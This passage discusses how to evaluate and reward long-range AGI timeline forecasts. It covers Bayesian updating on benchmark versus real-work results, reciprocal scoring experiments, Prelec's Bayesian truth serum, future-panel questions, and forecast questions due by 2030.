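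new odds = old odds × (probability of the result on the short-timeline view / probability of the result on the long-timeline view)

Suppose people with short timelines give a 70% chance that AI will pass a certain benchmark score this year, and people with long timelines give 65%. The first group gives a 50% chance that by a certain date AI will do a typical week of a researcher's work unaided, and the second gives 10%. These figures are invented, but we would expect this pattern if the two groups disagree about what benchmarks mean.

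| | Benchmark question | Real-work question |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given by people with short timelines | 70% | 50% |
| Probability given by people with long timelines | 65% | 10% |
| Observer's confidence in short timelines after a "yes" | 52% | 83% |
| Observer's confidence in short timelines after a "no" | 46% | 36% |

A single real-work result can move the observer's estimate by 33 percentage points, while the benchmark result moves it by four at most. If the short-timeline view is correct, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favour would take an average of about 530 independent questions like the benchmark one, but only six like the real-work one. Nobody could collect 530 independent questions about AI, because results from the same year share causes.

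By the same arithmetic, a good year for benchmarks shouldn't make anyone much more confident in short timelines if people with long timelines expected it too. The change in confidence should depend on how much more strongly one side expected the result.

### Reciprocal scoring

Another approach is to reward long-range forecasts directly, as the persuasion tournament did with reciprocal scoring. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing forecasters with strong records into separate groups and rewarding each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median forecast.

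Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if people all expect each other to aim for the truth, they naturally converge on accurate answers without communicating. But they could also converge on other answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Each answer is stable because anyone who deviates from it loses the prize.

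But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious work, and everyone expects such work to lead to the same answer, then only the high-effort answer is stable. The method therefore needs forecasters with strong records, and it depends on the assumption that careful people will agree.

To test the method, Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups in June 2021. All of them forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Each group had five $100 prizes, which went to the most accurate forecasters in one group, to those whose forecasts were closest to a superforecaster panel's in another, and to people drawn at random in the control group. Seventeen superforecasters answered separately, with prizes for accuracy. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations of the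 control group's errors.

| Prizes went to | Median error | Median time taken |
|---|---|---|
| People drawn at random | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| The most accurate | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Those closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| The most accurate superforecasters | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat random prizes. On another measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that ordinary scoring did. That measure is less reliable because it favours people who give narrow ranges.

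The experiment also randomized whose prizes depended on accuracy, so it cleanly tests the effect of a stake. The stake improved the median by 0.19 standard deviations. The superforecasters beat the paid group by a further 0.34, but they also spent more than three times as long on the questions.

These questions resolved within four weeks, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works over decades. A second study asked two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. Without communicating, the teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. But their agreement didn't guarantee accuracy. Their combined median forecast for total deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

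### Guessing the consensus

Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's median, can penalize them for reporting a minority view. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 but expects the other group's median to be 20%. Under a squared-error reward, her best answer is 20%. If she is right about the other group, honestly answering 50% would add 0.3² = 0.09 to her penalty. In the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 people who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the average difference was only about 15%.

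Karger, Monrad and colleagues argue that a forecaster who knows a fact that others have missed can still use it in her forecast. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But this argument doesn't help when people know the same facts and draw different conclusions, as they do about AGI.

In the persuasion tournament, participants with lower estimates of catastrophic risk were better at predicting other people's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* counts this as one reason to trust the superforecasters' lower estimates. It is a weak reason, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, so predicting others' forecasts well may only show that a participant shares their views. If the group median is 5%, someone who believes 5% can guess it without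 any insight, while someone who believes 40% is likely to guess too high.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that such measures are imperfect proxies for accuracy. They recommend asking people to forecast both the event itself and the other group's median. For AGI, a large gap between a person's two answers would reveal a minority view that reciprocal scoring alone would hide.

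### Bayesian truth serum

The economist and psychologist Dražen Prelec designed a method in 2004 that doesn't penalize minority opinions in this way. In his Bayesian truth serum, each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share giving it / predicted share)

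Here the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A separate part of the score rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

Suppose 30% of researchers say that AGI will arrive before 2040, but everyone predicted that 20% would say so. The 30% score ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and the 70% who said it will arrive later score ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. The minority answer scores higher because more researchers gave it than predicted.

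This encourages honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who expects AGI before 2040 will usually think this opinion is more widespread than other people realise. They therefore expect their true opinion to be the surprisingly common one, which makes it the best one to report.

A related method, called choice-matching, scores people partly on the predictions made by others who gave the same answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues cite a proof that choice-matching makes honest answers worthwhile, as long as everyone starts with the same expectations about how common each opinion is. They also cite a 2017 study in which Prelec's method made people more honest in online surveys.

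However, these methods are designed only to elicit honest answers. If AI researchers sincerely hold a mistaken view, the truth serum will accurately measure that mistaken view. It would be most useful for people with a motive to misstate their timelines, such as employees who don't want to contradict their company. It doesn't directly reward respondents for researching the question more carefully.

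### Asking what a future panel will say

LEAP takes a third approach by asking forecasters to predict what its panel will conclude at a later date. The panel will have seen more evidence by then, so forecasters who disagree with today's consensus can be rewarded if the panel later agrees with them.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2050 a 60% chance, while the panel's median is 40%. If an organiser pays her to match today's median, she should answer 40%. If the organiser pays her to predict the median in 2030, and she expects new evidence to move the panel halfway towards her view, she should answer 50%, which reflects half of her disagreement with the panel.

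A later vote gives the panel more evidence but makes forecasters wait longer for their reward. Forecasters must also predict who will be on the panel and what biases its members will have. None of LEAP's questions about what the panel will conclude in 2030 or later has resolved, so nobody knows how well this method works over that many years.

An organiser can also choose not to offer a reward. Discussing the persuasion tournament, Astral Codex Ten says that at some point you have to trust people with good records to answer honestly. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that the tournament's long-range forecasts are more like opinion polls than predictions. Both can be true, because a skilled forecaster's honest opinion is still untested at that range.

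### Questions due by 2030

Within about four years, some existing forecasts will help show which of the rival views is more accurate. The most useful questions are the ones where the two sides gave very different probabilities.

| Question | Forecasts on record |
|---|---|
| Will HLMI exist by the end of 2030? | About 50% from the typical AI Digest participant; just under 20% from the 2023 AI Impacts survey |
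| Will the philosopher Nick Bostrom have said by 2030 that AGI exists? | 9% from experts; 1% from superforecasters (2022) |
| When will AI complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success? | 2030 from LEAP's experts; 2028 from its superforecasters (spring 2026) |
| Which of LEAP's scenarios will best match reality at the end of 2030? | The average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow |
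| Will a company announce AGI before 2030? | 71% on Kalshi (June 2026) |

The HLMI question is the most informative of these because either answer would be meaningful evidence. If HLMI exists by the end of 2030, the result favours the AI Digest participants over the surveyed researchers by about 2.5 to 1, so someone who started at even odds would move to 71% confidence in the participants. If it doesn't, the result favours the researchers by about 1.6 to 1, and the same person would move to 62% confidence in the researchers.

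The question about eight-hour tasks may show whether experts or superforecasters are now better at predicting benchmarks, but it won't settle a dispute like the one between Lifland and Erdil. Settling that requires events that people with short timelines expect before AGI and people with long timelines don't. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI independently completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. They argue that either event should lead people to reconsider long timelines.

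The persuasion tournament also has questions due in 2030 on labour force participation in rich countries and on the share of US output from software and information services. These indicators measure AI's effects more directly than benchmarks do, but they may change too late to help judge timelines. Someone who expects AGI in 2031 could still expect fairly normal employment figures for 2030.

Tetlock and colleagues propose that rivals choose such questions together. Each side nominates questions that it thinks the other will find difficult, states its probabilities, and commits in advance to how much each result would change its mind. In their example, one side gives a result a 10% chance and the other 50%, so that result would favour the second side by 5 to 1. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock add that good early indicators should be closely related to the long-range outcome but only weakly related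 to one another, since several versions of the same benchmark provide little more information than one.

The 2030 results will also test the transfer argument. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether the best forecasters on the tournament's early questions also do best over five to eight years, and whether those who do well at that range have different views about long-run risk. This would test individual forecasters, including AI specialists, over a longer range than the first 38 results did, although eight years is still much shorter than the horizon of a forecast for 2060.
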